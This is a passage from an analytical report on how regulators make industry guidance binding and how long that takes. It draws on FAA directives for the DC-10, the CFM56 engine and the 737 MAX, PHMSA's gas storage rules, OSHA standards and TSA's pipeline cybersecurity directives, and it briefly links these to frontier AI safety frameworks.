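The French commission that investigated the crash criticised the FAA for not issuing a directive after Windsor. It recommended directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". The FAA, however, considered it unclear whether a directive would have prevented the crash, since the records already showed the plate as fitted.

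That doubt is reasonable about the plate. A directive would have made the plate compulsory, but an airline relying on the false records would have believed it complied. Only a physical check of the door would have revealed that the plate was missing. But the commission also judged the modifications inadequate and noted that nobody had addressed the floor. A directive requiring the NTSB's two recommendations might have saved the aircraft even if a worker had closed the door badly. By relying on bulletins, the FAA let the manufacturer decide both how much to change and whether the changes were compulsory.

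The FAA did not review cargo doors on other airliners until 1989. In February of that year a United Airlines 747 lost a cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after a similar incident on a Pan Am 747 in 1987. Finding a weakness in one design does little to protect passengers on other designs unless the agency checks those designs for it too.

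### The CFM56-7B fan blade

The CFM56-7B engine powers many Boeing 737s. It has 24 titanium fan blades, each with a root called a dovetail that fits into a slot in a rotating disk. On 27 August 2016 a blade broke at the root on a Southwest Airlines flight, and debris tore a hole in the fuselage. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Final Report* records no injuries among the 104 people on board.

The manufacturer, CFM International, issued a bulletin in March 2017 with instructions for checking the blades ultrasonically without removing the engine from the wing. On 25 August, almost a year after the failure, the FAA proposed to make the check compulsory for certain engines. The investigation had not yet established why the blade broke, so the agency called its proposal an interim action.

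In *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2017), the FAA estimated that the proposed check would affect 220 engines on US aircraft and cost $170 in labour for each, or $37,400 in total. Engines that had flown more than 15,000 cycles (roughly, flights) since their last visit to a repair shop would need the check within six months. Other engines with certain types of blade would have 18 months, or until mechanics next lubricated the blades if that came sooner.

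CFM asked the FAA to shorten the deadline, but Southwest objected, according to *‘Uncontained’ CFM56-7 FBO Failures*, a timeline by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The airline said that 109 of its engines were affected and that it did not track cycles for each blade. Comments closed on 10 October 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required a one-time check in Europe on 26 March 2018, but the FAA had still not issued its rule.

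On 17 April 2018 an engine blade broke on Southwest Flight 1380 from New York to Dallas. Part of the engine's cover knocked out a window, and the passenger beside it died. It was the first passenger death on a US airline since 2009.

Even a prompt final rule might not have prevented this. The blades had flown more than 32,000 cycles since they were new but only 10,712 since their last overhaul in November 2012, so the engine probably belonged in the slower group. Mechanics had lubricated the blades six times since that overhaul, about once every 11 months. If the FAA had finished its rule at the end of 2017, and if these blades were among the listed types, the next lubrication could have come before or after April. The European directive might not have caught the crack in time either, because EASA had proposed to give operators nine months.

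Mechanics had already inspected the blades under the older requirements. At the last overhaul they used a fluorescent dye that seeps into surface cracks, but the Flight Safety Foundation reported that this method missed the damage. The delay therefore left airlines relying on a weaker method after the manufacturer had published a better one.

After the death, CFM and both regulators acted within three days. CFM issued a new bulletin on 20 April, and the same day the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring the check within 20 days, according to AIN's *FAA Issues Emergency AD on CFM56 Turbofans* (2018). The directive covered blades with more than 30,000 cycles, on about 681 engines worldwide. On 1 May the FAA extended the requirement to blades with more than 20,000 cycles. CFM International said this version fully adopted the inspections in its bulletin.

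Southwest finished checking more than 35,000 blades in the second week of May. It had a head start, as it said the day after the accident that it had already inspected more than half of its 737-700s and 737-800s. The FAA's estimate of $170 an engine left out the flights the airline had to cancel, which by its own count were about 1 percent of its flights on one day. Still, the airline finished a much larger job in weeks than the one the FAA had proposed to spread over months. It also began to track every blade by serial number.

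| Date | Step | Which blades or engines | When to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | FAA proposal | Engines with over 15,000 cycles since a shop visit; others with listed blades | Once, within 6 months; for the others, within 18 months or at the next lubrication |
| 20 April 2018 | FAA emergency directive | Blades with over 30,000 cycles | Once, within 20 days |
| 1 May 2018 | FAA follow-on directive | Blades with over 20,000 cycles | By 31 August, then every 3,000 cycles |
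| January 2019 | EASA directive | Blades on most engines, normally before they pass 17,000 cycles | Then every 1,600 cycles |

The requirements became stricter as engineers learned more. The FAA and EASA eventually issued ten directives on the ultrasonic check, and the industry had found 23 cracked blades by the time of the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019). In late July 2026, CFM enlarged the area that mechanics must scan. Within two days, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) proposed making the change compulsory, on the grounds that the larger area was needed to detect all potential cracks. The FAA made a similar proposal. So for more than seven years, airlines could have missed some cracks even while complying fully with the law.

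### The 737 MAX directive

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found that a sensor had sent the aircraft false readings of its angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, as AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018) reported. The directive came nine days after the crash. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), Boeing's analysis showed that a falsely high reading from a single sensor could make the flight control system push the nose down repeatedly. The crew might then struggle to control the aircraft, which could lose a lot of height and possibly hit the ground.

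The directive required operators to change the flight manual within three days. The new pages described how pilots should respond if the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, kept moving without their command. The FAA did not require any change to the software that moved the stabiliser. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the version published in December, put the cost at one hour's work for each of 45 US aircraft, or $3,825 in total. The FAA called the directive an interim action and said it might consider further rules if a final solution emerged. The public had until 22 January 2019 to comment.

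On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the type three days later.

The FAA's later decisions are better evidence that the procedure was wrong than the second crash is, because a crew can fail to carry out a sound procedure. The FAA's directive also did not directly bind a foreign airline, although aviation authorities commonly follow the country responsible for a design, as the FAA does with foreign aircraft. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), a proposal to replace the 2018 directive, the FAA concluded that final corrective action was necessary. The rule it adopted that November required new flight control software and new crew procedures. Operators also had to reroute wiring, test the angle of attack sensors and make a test flight before returning each aircraft to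 service, according to the FAA's summary.

The 2018 directive therefore made an inadequate remedy compulsory. It left the dangerous behaviour in place and relied on pilots to recognise and counter it in time. The compulsory inspection at Davis-Besse had a similar weakness, since an operator could carry it out correctly without removing the danger. A quick directive can still be better than none while engineers work on a permanent repair. But even with a revised manual, the FAA must still decide whether the aircraft is safe enough to fly in the meantime.

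### Why most bulletins stay voluntary

Manufacturers use service bulletins for all kinds of changes, and according to the FAA's 2011 guidance, they write some to improve reliability or save money. The usual argument against making every bulletin compulsory, even after cases like the DC-10, is that most concern minor matters and that doing so would overwhelm operators with duties that did little for safety.

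CFM issued about 15 bulletins in one series for the CFM56-7B engine family between March 2017 and April 2018, if it numbered them in sequence. Its fan blade bulletins from those two months were numbered 72-1019 and 72-1033. Another bulletin in the series, from March 2018, recommended that operators remove seven gearshafts from a faulty production batch when they next overhauled the gearbox. A gearshaft from that batch had broken in flight the year before, and the aircraft had landed safely on its other engine.

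Each directive also brings legal work. An operator that wants to depart from a compulsory step has to ask the FAA, and flying with the step undone is a violation even if it makes no difference to safety. In 2008, suspected breaches of one directive on McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliners led the FAA to set up a joint review with the industry, and that review produced the "required for compliance" label. The FAA hoped that clearer bulletins would keep fleet-wide compliance problems from disrupting air travel. If regulators made every bulletin compulsory, such disputes would multiply, and manufacturers might hesitate to publish useful but optional advice.

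The reply is a convincing argument for selecting among bulletins, as section 39.5 requires the FAA to do, but it does not excuse the DC-10 or fan blade decisions. The FAA had already identified both hazards, and had even drafted an emergency directive for the door and published a proposed rule for the blade.

Selection also depends on someone recognising what a bulletin is about. The wiring bulletin of May 1972 described latches that did not close fully, the same fault that caused the American Airlines aircraft to lose its door 13 days later. The bulletin looked minor because McDonnell Douglas presented it as a way to avoid delays.

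## What happens when industry writes the method that the law then requires?

A service bulletin comes from one manufacturer and concerns one product. In many industries, regulators instead take the technical content of their rules from documents that the whole industry has drafted, as the NRC did with the ASME method for inspecting vessel heads. Frontier AI developers also write their own safety frameworks, so it matters whether a regulator can turn such documents into good law. Underground gas storage is a useful test because the regulator tried two ways of making the same industry documents binding and changed its mind about which was easier to enforce.

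### How a private document becomes law

When a US agency incorporates a document by reference, its rule must name the edition and the parts that apply. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and the agency must explain how the public can read the document. The agency can leave parts out or add its own conditions.

Agencies do this partly because industry has the expertise. Engineers who run gas wells, for example, usually know more about them than officials do. Incorporation is also quick once a document exists. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the national trade association for oil and gas companies, spent more than four years developing its two practices on gas storage. The regulator made both binding about 15 months after API published the second.

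Congress also favours industry standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of government-written ones "when practical and consistent with applicable laws". These bodies are private organisations that write standards by an agreed procedure. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates gas storage, had incorporated more than 80 industry standards by the time of its *Pipeline Safety* (2025).

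### Two decades of advice

US companies store natural gas underground at about 400 sites. Most are old oil and gas fields, and the rest are aquifers or salt caverns. PHMSA had long regulated the pipes at the surface but had no rules for the wells below ground. Some states had rules for wells, but only at sites serving pipelines within the state. That left 197 interstate sites with no safety rules for their wells, according to the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2016).

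On 7 April 1992, volatile liquids escaped from a salt cavern near Brenham, Texas, and formed a cloud of gas that exploded. Three people died and hospitals treated 21 more. The NTSB recommended that PHMSA's predecessor write safety requirements for underground storage of volatile liquids and natural gas. That agency held a public meeting in 1994, at which most participants spoke well of industry practice and state regulation and saw no immediate need for federal rules, as PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2020) recounts.

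In July 1997 the agency instead issued an advisory bulletin to inform operators about two API guides and one by the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, a body of oil- and gas-producing states. All three guides dealt with salt caverns, although most gas storage is in old oil and gas fields. So an operator willing to follow the advice might have found nothing in it about its kind of site.

Accidents continued. In January 2001, gas from a failed well near Hutchinson, Kansas, travelled nine miles underground, came up through abandoned wells and exploded, killing two people. In 2004 a storage well in Texas burned for six and a half days. The association of state pipeline regulators passed a resolution in 2010 supporting federal rules.

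By 2012 API had begun work on new guidance, and PHMSA, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and five state agencies took part. API published Recommended Practice 1170, on salt caverns, in July 2015, and Recommended Practice 1171, on old oil and gas fields and aquifers, in September. Both use "shall" for what an operator must do to conform to the document and "should" for what API only advises.

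A few weeks later, on 23 October 2015, Southern California Gas discovered a leak in a well at its Aliso Canyon storage field in Los Angeles County. The well dated from 1953 and had been used for gas storage since 1972. It leaked for nearly four months and released about 5.7 billion cubic feet of gas, the largest methane leak from a gas storage site in US history. More than 5,000 households had to leave their homes temporarily. The company and its parent later put their costs at $913 million.

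PHMSA responded on 5 February 2016 with another advisory bulletin. It listed 12 steps for operators, such as testing safety valves and monitoring wells for corrosion, and urged them to apply the new API practices. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), which represents pipeline companies, had already petitioned PHMSA on 20 January, while the well was still leaking, to make both practices binding. It preferred a single federal standard to rules that varied by state.

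In June 2016 Congress gave PHMSA two years to set minimum standards for gas storage. It told the agency to consider consensus standards and avoid a significant economic impact on end users. In October a federal task force on the leak recommended that PHMSA adopt the API practices in a way it could enforce.

### Every "should" becomes "shall"

PHMSA issued an interim final rule on 19 December 2016, six months after the statute. The rule took effect on 18 January 2017, before the agency had considered public comments. PHMSA justified this by arguing that corroding wells were an immediate threat. The trade associations replied that it was hard to claim an emergency when PHMSA itself expected companies to apply the practices voluntarily to between 85 and 100 percent of wells. Their objection was reasonable for most wells, but a voluntary programme gave PHMSA no power over operators that stayed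 out of it.

PHMSA's main difficulty was that API had written many important safety measures as recommendations, which PHMSA feared it could not enforce. It therefore made all the non-mandatory language compulsory, including every "should". An operator could depart from a provision only if it explained in writing why following it was both impracticable and unnecessary for safety at that site. An expert had to review the explanation and a senior executive had to sign it. PHMSA planned to read these explanations during inspections and could order an operator to stop a departure that harmed safety.

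Four trade associations, including API itself, petitioned PHMSA to reconsider the rule on the day it took effect. They still wanted the practices to be law, but in API's original wording. Their *Comments of the American Gas Association* (AGA, API, APGA and INGAA, 2017) gives examples of what happened when "may" and "can" also became "shall". API had written that an operator "may" use contractors, and a literal reader could now take this as a duty to use them. Another provision concerned plugging other companies' wells, which a storage operator could not control.

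Some of their examples were weaker. They complained that operators would have to move the pipe while pumping cement around it, which could damage the seal or leave the pipe stuck. But API's text recommended this only "when feasible", and an operator could have explained why it was dangerous at a particular well. Their criticism of the test for departures was stronger. An operator had to show that a step was both impracticable and unnecessary, so it could not skip a step that was easy but pointless.

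They also objected to the deadline. Existing sites had one year to comply, and the associations estimated that reviewing the paper file for one well often took 5 to 10 hours. For an operator with 500 wells, that came to up to 30 months of one person's work.

### The reversal

In June 2017, before any site had to comply with the converted provisions, PHMSA suspended their enforcement. In its notice, *Pipeline Safety*, it promised not to cite operators for breaching them until one year after it published a final rule, though it kept its powers to deal with hazardous conditions. Existing sites had until January 2018 to comply, and the duties for new sites applied only to those built after 18 July 2017.

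PHMSA expected to finish the final rule by January 2018 but published it in February 2020. Texas had meanwhile challenged the interim rule in a federal appeals court, which put the case on hold until the final rule came out. The final rule restored API's wording and dropped the written explanations. PHMSA estimated that the final rule would save $11 million a year compared with the interim rule, partly because of these changes and partly because operators would have to notify the agency about less of their maintenance work. In 2016 PHMSA had expected only about 12 operators a year to write explanations, at 8 hours each, but the associations had told it that this was probably a significant underestimate.

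The final rule was stricter than API's documents in some respects. PHMSA required operators to assess 40 percent of their wells within four years, generally starting with the riskiest, and the rest within seven, then to reassess them at least every seven years. PHMSA also extended section 8 of Recommended Practice 1171, on risk management, to salt caverns. In its practice for salt caverns, API had told operators to take a "holistic and comprehensive approach" to monitoring but had given few details on how.

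In July 2025 PHMSA adopted the second editions of both practices, which API had published in November 2022. It used a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone submits an adverse comment. The new editions became binding on 1 January 2026. But the American Gas Association (AGA) and INGAA had asked for another year, and PHMSA's *Notice of Limited Enforcement Discretion for Direct Final Rule* (2025) allows operators to follow either edition until 1 January 2027.

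### What one provision required under each version

Section 9.3.2 of the first edition of Recommended Practice 1171 says that an operator "should monitor for tubular corrosion", meaning corrosion of the steel pipes in a well. It also says the operator should use a risk assessment to judge how the corrosion affects the well's integrity and operating pressure. This was one of the more important recommendations because PHMSA had given corrosion as a main reason for its emergency rule, since storage wells generally have no protective coating and many are more than 50 years old.

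The associations wanted operators to decide how to monitor. They argued that if PHMSA read the provision as requiring inspection tools in both the inner tubing and the outer casing of every well, the cost would be high and the work itself could create risks.

| Version | Status of the provision | What an operator owed under federal law if it did not monitor for corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory bulletin, February 2016 | Advice | Nothing |
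| Interim final rule, December 2016 | Compulsory, from January 2018 for existing sites | A written explanation, with an expert's review and an executive's signature |
| Suspension, June 2017 | Compulsory, but PHMSA would not cite breaches | The same explanation on paper, but with no citation for failing to write it |
| Final rule, February 2020 | A recommendation that supports broader duties | Proof that it met the broader duties in another way |
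| Update, July 2025 | The second edition applies, but operators may use the first until January 2027 | Under the first edition, the same as in 2020 |

Suppose an inspector finds that an operator has never checked a well from 1953 for corrosion. Under the interim rule, the inspector would have asked for either monitoring results or a signed explanation, and an operator with neither would have been in breach.

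Under the final rule, the inspector has to start from the broader duties. Section 8 requires the operator to "develop, implement, and document" a programme to manage risk, and section 9.3 requires it to evaluate and monitor the integrity of its wells. The inspector must then show that the operator could not meet those duties at this well without monitoring corrosion. That is probably easy for an old, uncoated well, but it would be harder if the well were newer or the operator had relied on another test.

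### Is the original wording easier to enforce?

PHMSA said the original wording gave it a "stronger basis" for enforcement than the interim rule. It argued that API's text was easier for everyone to understand and contained enough broad duties. PHMSA could still enforce a recommendation wherever an operator needed to follow it to meet one of those duties. The associations had made the same argument in 2017.

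This argument is unconvincing for a single safety measure such as corrosion monitoring. API defines "should" as "advised but not required", so an operator can ignore a recommendation and still conform to the document. The interim rule required operators to justify each omission, but under the final rule PHMSA must prove that the omission mattered. The associations' position was also inconsistent. If PHMSA could already enforce "should" much as it enforced "shall", changing the word would not have added the heavy burden they described.

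The argument is stronger when applied to the interim rule as a whole. Some of the converted provisions made no sense as duties, and operators could have used them to attack the rule in court. Inspectors might have spent much of their time reading explanations for trivial departures. ENSTOR, a storage company, complained that PHMSA had no standards for rejecting an explanation and offered no appeal. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) objected that PHMSA would not read an explanation until it inspected the site, and by then the operator might have been doing something harmful for some time.

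These are reasons against converting every provision, but PHMSA could have converted some. EDF suggested reviewing the recommendations one by one to decide which to make compulsory. PHMSA replied that it did not know enough about which ones were practical and necessary at each site. Yet the associations had already given it a list of at least 30 entries that they considered unsuitable as legal requirements, with reasons for each. The list was incomplete and reflected the industry's interests, but PHMSA could reasonably have started from it.

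PHMSA could also have kept a simpler form of explanation. When it adopted an API practice on public awareness in 2005, it said it did not mean to turn every "should" into "shall", but that operators should record why they had not followed a recommendation. The associations called even this onerous but offered to accept it in place of the interim rule's procedure. PHMSA instead dropped the explanations altogether, conceding more than the associations had asked for in that offer.

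The final rule requires operators to keep records of their risk programmes for the life of the site, including the reasons for their decisions. An inspector can still ask how an operator decided that a well did not need corrosion monitoring. There is no enforcement record to show which wording works better, because PHMSA stopped enforcing the converted provisions before any of them applied.

### Objections to industry-written methods

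The most obvious objection is self-interest, since the companies that write a method also pay to follow it. Michigan's environmental regulator complained that the interim rule often left operators to decide what risks their sites faced and how to deal with them. Defenders of the API practices answer that federal and state officials helped to develop them. The associations also said the drafters had studied state regulations and found none that covered the full variety of storage sites. A state that takes part in the federal programme can still impose stricter rules on sites that serve pipelines within its borders.

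EDF, the campaign group Gas Free Seneca and some private citizens pointed out that API's salt cavern practice had no proper section on risk management. PHMSA agreed and added a risk management requirement in 2020. API's second edition, published two years later, covers the subject. Outside criticism can therefore improve an industry's method, provided that the regulator asks for comments and acts on them.

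The second editions give mixed evidence of self-interest. AGA's slides, *API RP 1170 1171 Second Edition Review*, report that the drafters considered every "shall" and "should" and added a few more requirements. The slides also note the removal of a fire code statement about fences and enclosures, followed by the word "Applause!" The change may have been sensible, but the people applauding were probably thinking of their own costs.

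A related complaint is that the wording is vague. States First, an initiative of state regulators, said that the practices needed "considerable wording revisions and additions" to work as regulations. API had written them to supplement regulation, and many provisions leave the choice of action to an engineer's judgement. PHMSA replied that sites differ too much for uniform instructions. It also refused requests to set a limit on acceptable risk, because its approach makes each operator responsible for finding and reducing its own risks. Flexible wording can work well if the regulator knows enough about a site to challenge the operator's judgement, but otherwise the operator in effect decides what the law requires.

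Another objection is that people may have to pay to read the law. API sells Recommended Practice 1171, *Functional Integrity of Natural Gas Storage in Depleted Hydrocarbon Reservoirs* (2022), and one reseller listed it at €189.33 before tax. Congress largely dealt with this problem for pipelines and gas storage through a 2011 law, amended in 2013, that bars PHMSA from incorporating a document unless the public can see it for free. API provides a read-only version online, so a resident near a storage field can check what the operator must do, though anyone who wants a copy to keep may have to buy one. For other agencies, the general rule requires only that the document be "reasonably available".

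The last common objection is that the law falls behind industry standards. Like an FAA directive, a PHMSA rule is tied to one edition of a standard, and PHMSA says that standards bodies usually revise their documents every three to five years. The second editions of the gas storage practices were more than three years old when they became binding and will be more than four years old when PHMSA stops accepting the first editions. API may be close to publishing a third by then. The same lag occurs outside gas storage. NIST's *Pipeline Safety* (2025), an entry in a federal database of incorporated standards, lists a 2017 edition of a pressure vessel inspection code in a rule that PHMSA issued in August 2025.

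But the delay has a purpose. If the law always followed the latest edition, API could change, and even weaken, operators' legal duties on its own. Citing a fixed edition forces the agency to review each change. That review need not take three years, but the agency should examine the changes properly. In July 2025 PHMSA said that most operators already complied with the new editions and that the difference in cost would be negligible. Three months later, AGA and INGAA told the agency that operators could need six to nine months to update their procedures and another six for training. Either the associations were exaggerating or PHMSA had misjudged how much the new editions would change.

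### What a regulator needs to reject or amend a draft

PHMSA was legally free to reject the API practices. The 1995 Act makes an exception where a consensus standard is impractical, and the 2016 statute only told PHMSA to consider such standards. But it had little choice in practice, because it faced a two-year deadline and, with no rules of its own for storage wells, would have had to start from nothing. A regulator with even a rough alternative ready is in a much stronger position. California was considering its own storage rules at the time, and EDF cited them as a model for risk management plans at salt caverns.

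The regulator also needs staff who know the sites. When PHMSA's experts visited a cross-section of storage facilities between May and July 2017, they saw that salt cavern operators were already applying the risk management section that API had written for other sites. PHMSA could therefore make that section compulsory for salt caverns with some confidence that it was practical. It had no comparable evidence about the hundreds of sites and thousands of wells to which individual recommendations might apply, so it left all the recommendations optional.

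Joining a drafting committee helps officials learn the subject and raise objections early. It can also make later criticism awkward, because an agency that rejects a document it helped develop may have to explain why it did not object sooner. Officials could avoid some of this by putting their disagreements on the public record while the committee is still working.

Finally, the regulator needs data on whether the method reduces harm. When PHMSA issued the interim rule, it could not find data to estimate how much testing the integrity of wells would reduce the risk of a leak, and it asked the public for help. The rule also required operators to report annually on their wells and maintenance, and to report serious leaks and signs of corrosion. Those reports could help PHMSA decide which of API's recommendations to make compulsory.

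## How long does the change take, and what makes it faster?

PHMSA wrote its first gas storage rule within six months of the statute that called for one, but more than 19 years after its first advice on the subject. One case can't show how long the change normally takes. The best measurement comes from workplace safety, where one agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), makes and enforces rules for nearly all US industries. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of 7 years and 9 months, with a range from 15 months to about 19 years.

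### Where the years go

GAO timed 58 OSHA standards from when OSHA first announced its work on each one to when it published the final rule. On average, OSHA took about 54 months to publish a proposal and another 39 to finish. The average total rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. But OSHA was also producing much less by then, with only 11 of the 58 standards coming after 1999.

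These figures probably understate the delay between a warning and a rule, because GAO left out standards that OSHA had not finished. One was a stricter limit on silica dust, which scars the lungs and causes cancer. GAO dated OSHA's work on it from 1997. But Michael Silverstein, a physician who had run Washington State's workplace safety programme, told a Senate committee that OSHA first took up the issue in 1974, after federal researchers called the existing limit inadequate (*Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH*, 2012).

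OSHA issued the silica rule in 2016. GAO had also named two other unfinished standards. OSHA began the one on beryllium in 2000 and finished it in 2017, and began the one on walking and working surfaces in 2003 and finished it in 2016. Even by GAO's way of counting, the three standards took between 13 and 19 years. They are not a fair sample, since all three had already been in progress for years when GAO chose them as examples, but they are no evidence that OSHA became faster after 2010.

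Gathering evidence takes much of the time. Courts overturn most agencies' rules only if the rules are arbitrary or unlawful, but OSHA must support its standards with "substantial evidence". In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down an OSHA limit on benzene because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA must also show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford it. Its staff gather much of this evidence by visiting worksites, generally with the employer's permission. OSHA officials estimated that consulting a panel of small businesses, which the law often requires, adds about eight months. If OSHA wants to survey an industry, preparing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year.

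Priorities also change. The political appointees who run OSHA typically serve about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes. In the late 1990s the agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office to an ergonomics rule, instead of the usual five or so, and work on other standards suffered.

OSHA issued the ergonomics rule within a year of proposing it, but Congress then cancelled it. The quickest of the 58 standards, which took 15 months, also failed. OSHA had tried to set or update limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the agency had not proved the risk from each substance. Two failures don't prove that haste was the cause, and the ergonomics rule had powerful political opponents. But the air contaminants case shows that an agency can save years by skipping evidence and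 then lose the whole rule.

Some other agencies have an easier task than OSHA. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a list of hazardous air pollutants (187 at the time of GAO's study), so the agency can regulate their sources without first proving that each pollutant is dangerous. It must also review those standards at least every eight years. The Mine Safety and Health Administration regulates only one industry, and courts review its rules under the more lenient test. The pollutant list suggests that a legislature can save an agency years by settling some questions in advance, although GAO thought these agencies too different from OSHA to serve as models.

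### Combustible dust

Fine dust from sugar, plastic or metal can explode if it hangs in the air near a flame or spark. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules, reviewed nearly 300 dust fires and explosions that had killed 119 workers. In 2006 it recommended that OSHA write a standard. An explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, killed 14 workers in 2008, and OSHA opened a rulemaking in 2009. Iron dust explosions in Gallatin killed another five workers in 2011. OSHA dropped the rulemaking from its agenda in 2017.

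Silverstein called it a "national embarrassment" that workers were still dying in this way nearly six years after the recommendation. But if OSHA had started in 2006 and worked at its average pace, it would have finished in about 2014, too late to prevent either accident. A standard could have protected those workers only if OSHA had started much earlier or had a much faster procedure.

In the meantime, OSHA can use the general duty clause, a part of its founding statute that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. It used the clause against Walmart after about 2,000 shoppers surged into a store in 2008 and trampled a worker to death. OSHA had no standard on crowds, but the duty was already binding. But to use the clause, OSHA must show that the industry recognises the hazard and that the employer failed to take reasonable precautions.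 That takes a lot of staff time and is hardest when a hazard is new.

Delay can be deadly even when nobody objects to a rule. Silverstein notes that employers, unions and other interested parties agreed unanimously on a crane standard in 2004, but OSHA did not issue it until 2010. Nearly 500 people died in crane accidents in between, though an earlier rule would not have saved all of them. California adopted its own rules for certifying crane operators during that period, and crane deaths there fell from ten in the three years before to two in the three years after. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that some of the national deaths were avoidable.

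### Emergency standards

OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard without first taking public comment if it shows that workers face "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect at once, but OSHA must replace it with a permanent one within six months. Since an ordinary standard takes more than seven years, OSHA can rarely meet that deadline unless most of the work is already done.

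OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or overturned all or part of five. The last one lowered the limit on asbestos exposure. OSHA estimated that six months under the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found the estimate too uncertain and said that OSHA could achieve many of the same benefits by enforcing the old limit better. OSHA would have even more trouble proving an emergency over a new hazard, because asbestos was one of the best-understood hazards in the workplace.

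Voluntary action can weaken the case further. In 2006 campaigners urged OSHA to issue an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring linked to severe lung disease in microwave popcorn factories. Officials thought they could probably prove grave danger, but manufacturers had already improved ventilation and begun to use less diacetyl, which made it harder to show that a standard was necessary. This reasoning is sound if every manufacturer acts, but otherwise it leaves workers at the slower firms unprotected.

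OSHA next used the power in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its standard requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or regularly tested, ruling that OSHA had probably exceeded its authority over workplace hazards. The mine safety agency has had more success with a similar power. Between 1987 and 2012, it issued five emergency standards and faced no court challenges to them.

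### Interim rules and deadlines set by statute

An interim final rule gives an agency more time because it can stay in force while the agency considers comments. According to GAO, legal scholars are concerned that cutting public input short may make rules worse. PHMSA's interim rule on gas storage supports that concern, since the agency suspended enforcement of the most disputed part six months after issuing the rule.

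In April 2026 PHMSA issued another set of direct final rules, which would adopt newer editions of industry standards from January 2027. If anyone objects to a rule, PHMSA must withdraw it and start again with a proposal, according to National Law Review's *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings to Update, Clarify, or Amend the Federal Pipeline* (2026). The procedure therefore suits routine updates much better than disputed new requirements.

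Congress can also set a deadline. Statutes or courts set timetables for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines do not explain the whole difference, because Congress excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, and OSHA had done some of the work in advance. In 2000, for example, Congress gave OSHA six months to revise its standard on infections from blood and did not require public comment. OSHA met the deadline, but it had started work about two years earlier.

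Agencies can also miss deadlines by more than a year. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, to make companies that run critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks. The final rule was due in October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). CISA missed that date and then its own target of September 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and will probably take effect in early 2027.

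The size of the task partly explains the delay, since CISA's proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. The delay in requiring background checks for front-line railway and public transport workers is harder to excuse. Congress set a deadline of August 2008, but the Department of Homeland Security's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) gave November 2026 as the target for the final rule. Deadlines seem to help most when Congress also removes procedural steps or when someone is willing to enforce them in court.

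### Pipeline cybersecurity

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening. Before 2021, it offered pipeline companies voluntary cybersecurity guidelines but did not track whether they followed them. Critics said companies applied the guidelines unevenly.

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines serving the East Coast for about a week. On 27 May TSA issued its first binding directive to pipeline companies. According to a Federal Register notice, they had to report cyberattacks to CISA, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, look for gaps in their security and plan how to close them. On 19 July TSA issued another directive, which listed specific protective measures.

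TSA could move so quickly because Congress had given it an unusual power. If its administrator decides that transport security requires immediate action, the agency must issue a directive without notice, comment or the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The power also overrides any executive order that requires a cost-benefit analysis, as TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-01D* explains. TSA could bind a whole group of companies in response to a general threat, whereas the NRC had to find evidence against Davis-Besse before it could draft an order for that plant.

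The drawback was that TSA learned about practical problems only after the duties were in force. In July 2022, a year after issuing the second directive, TSA rewrote it with "extensive input from industry stakeholders". It replaced many specific controls with what it called a performance-based approach, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *TSA updates cybersecurity directive for pipeline operators with enhanced flexibility*. Under this approach, TSA sets the outcome, such as keeping intruders from moving between networks, and each company decides how to achieve it.

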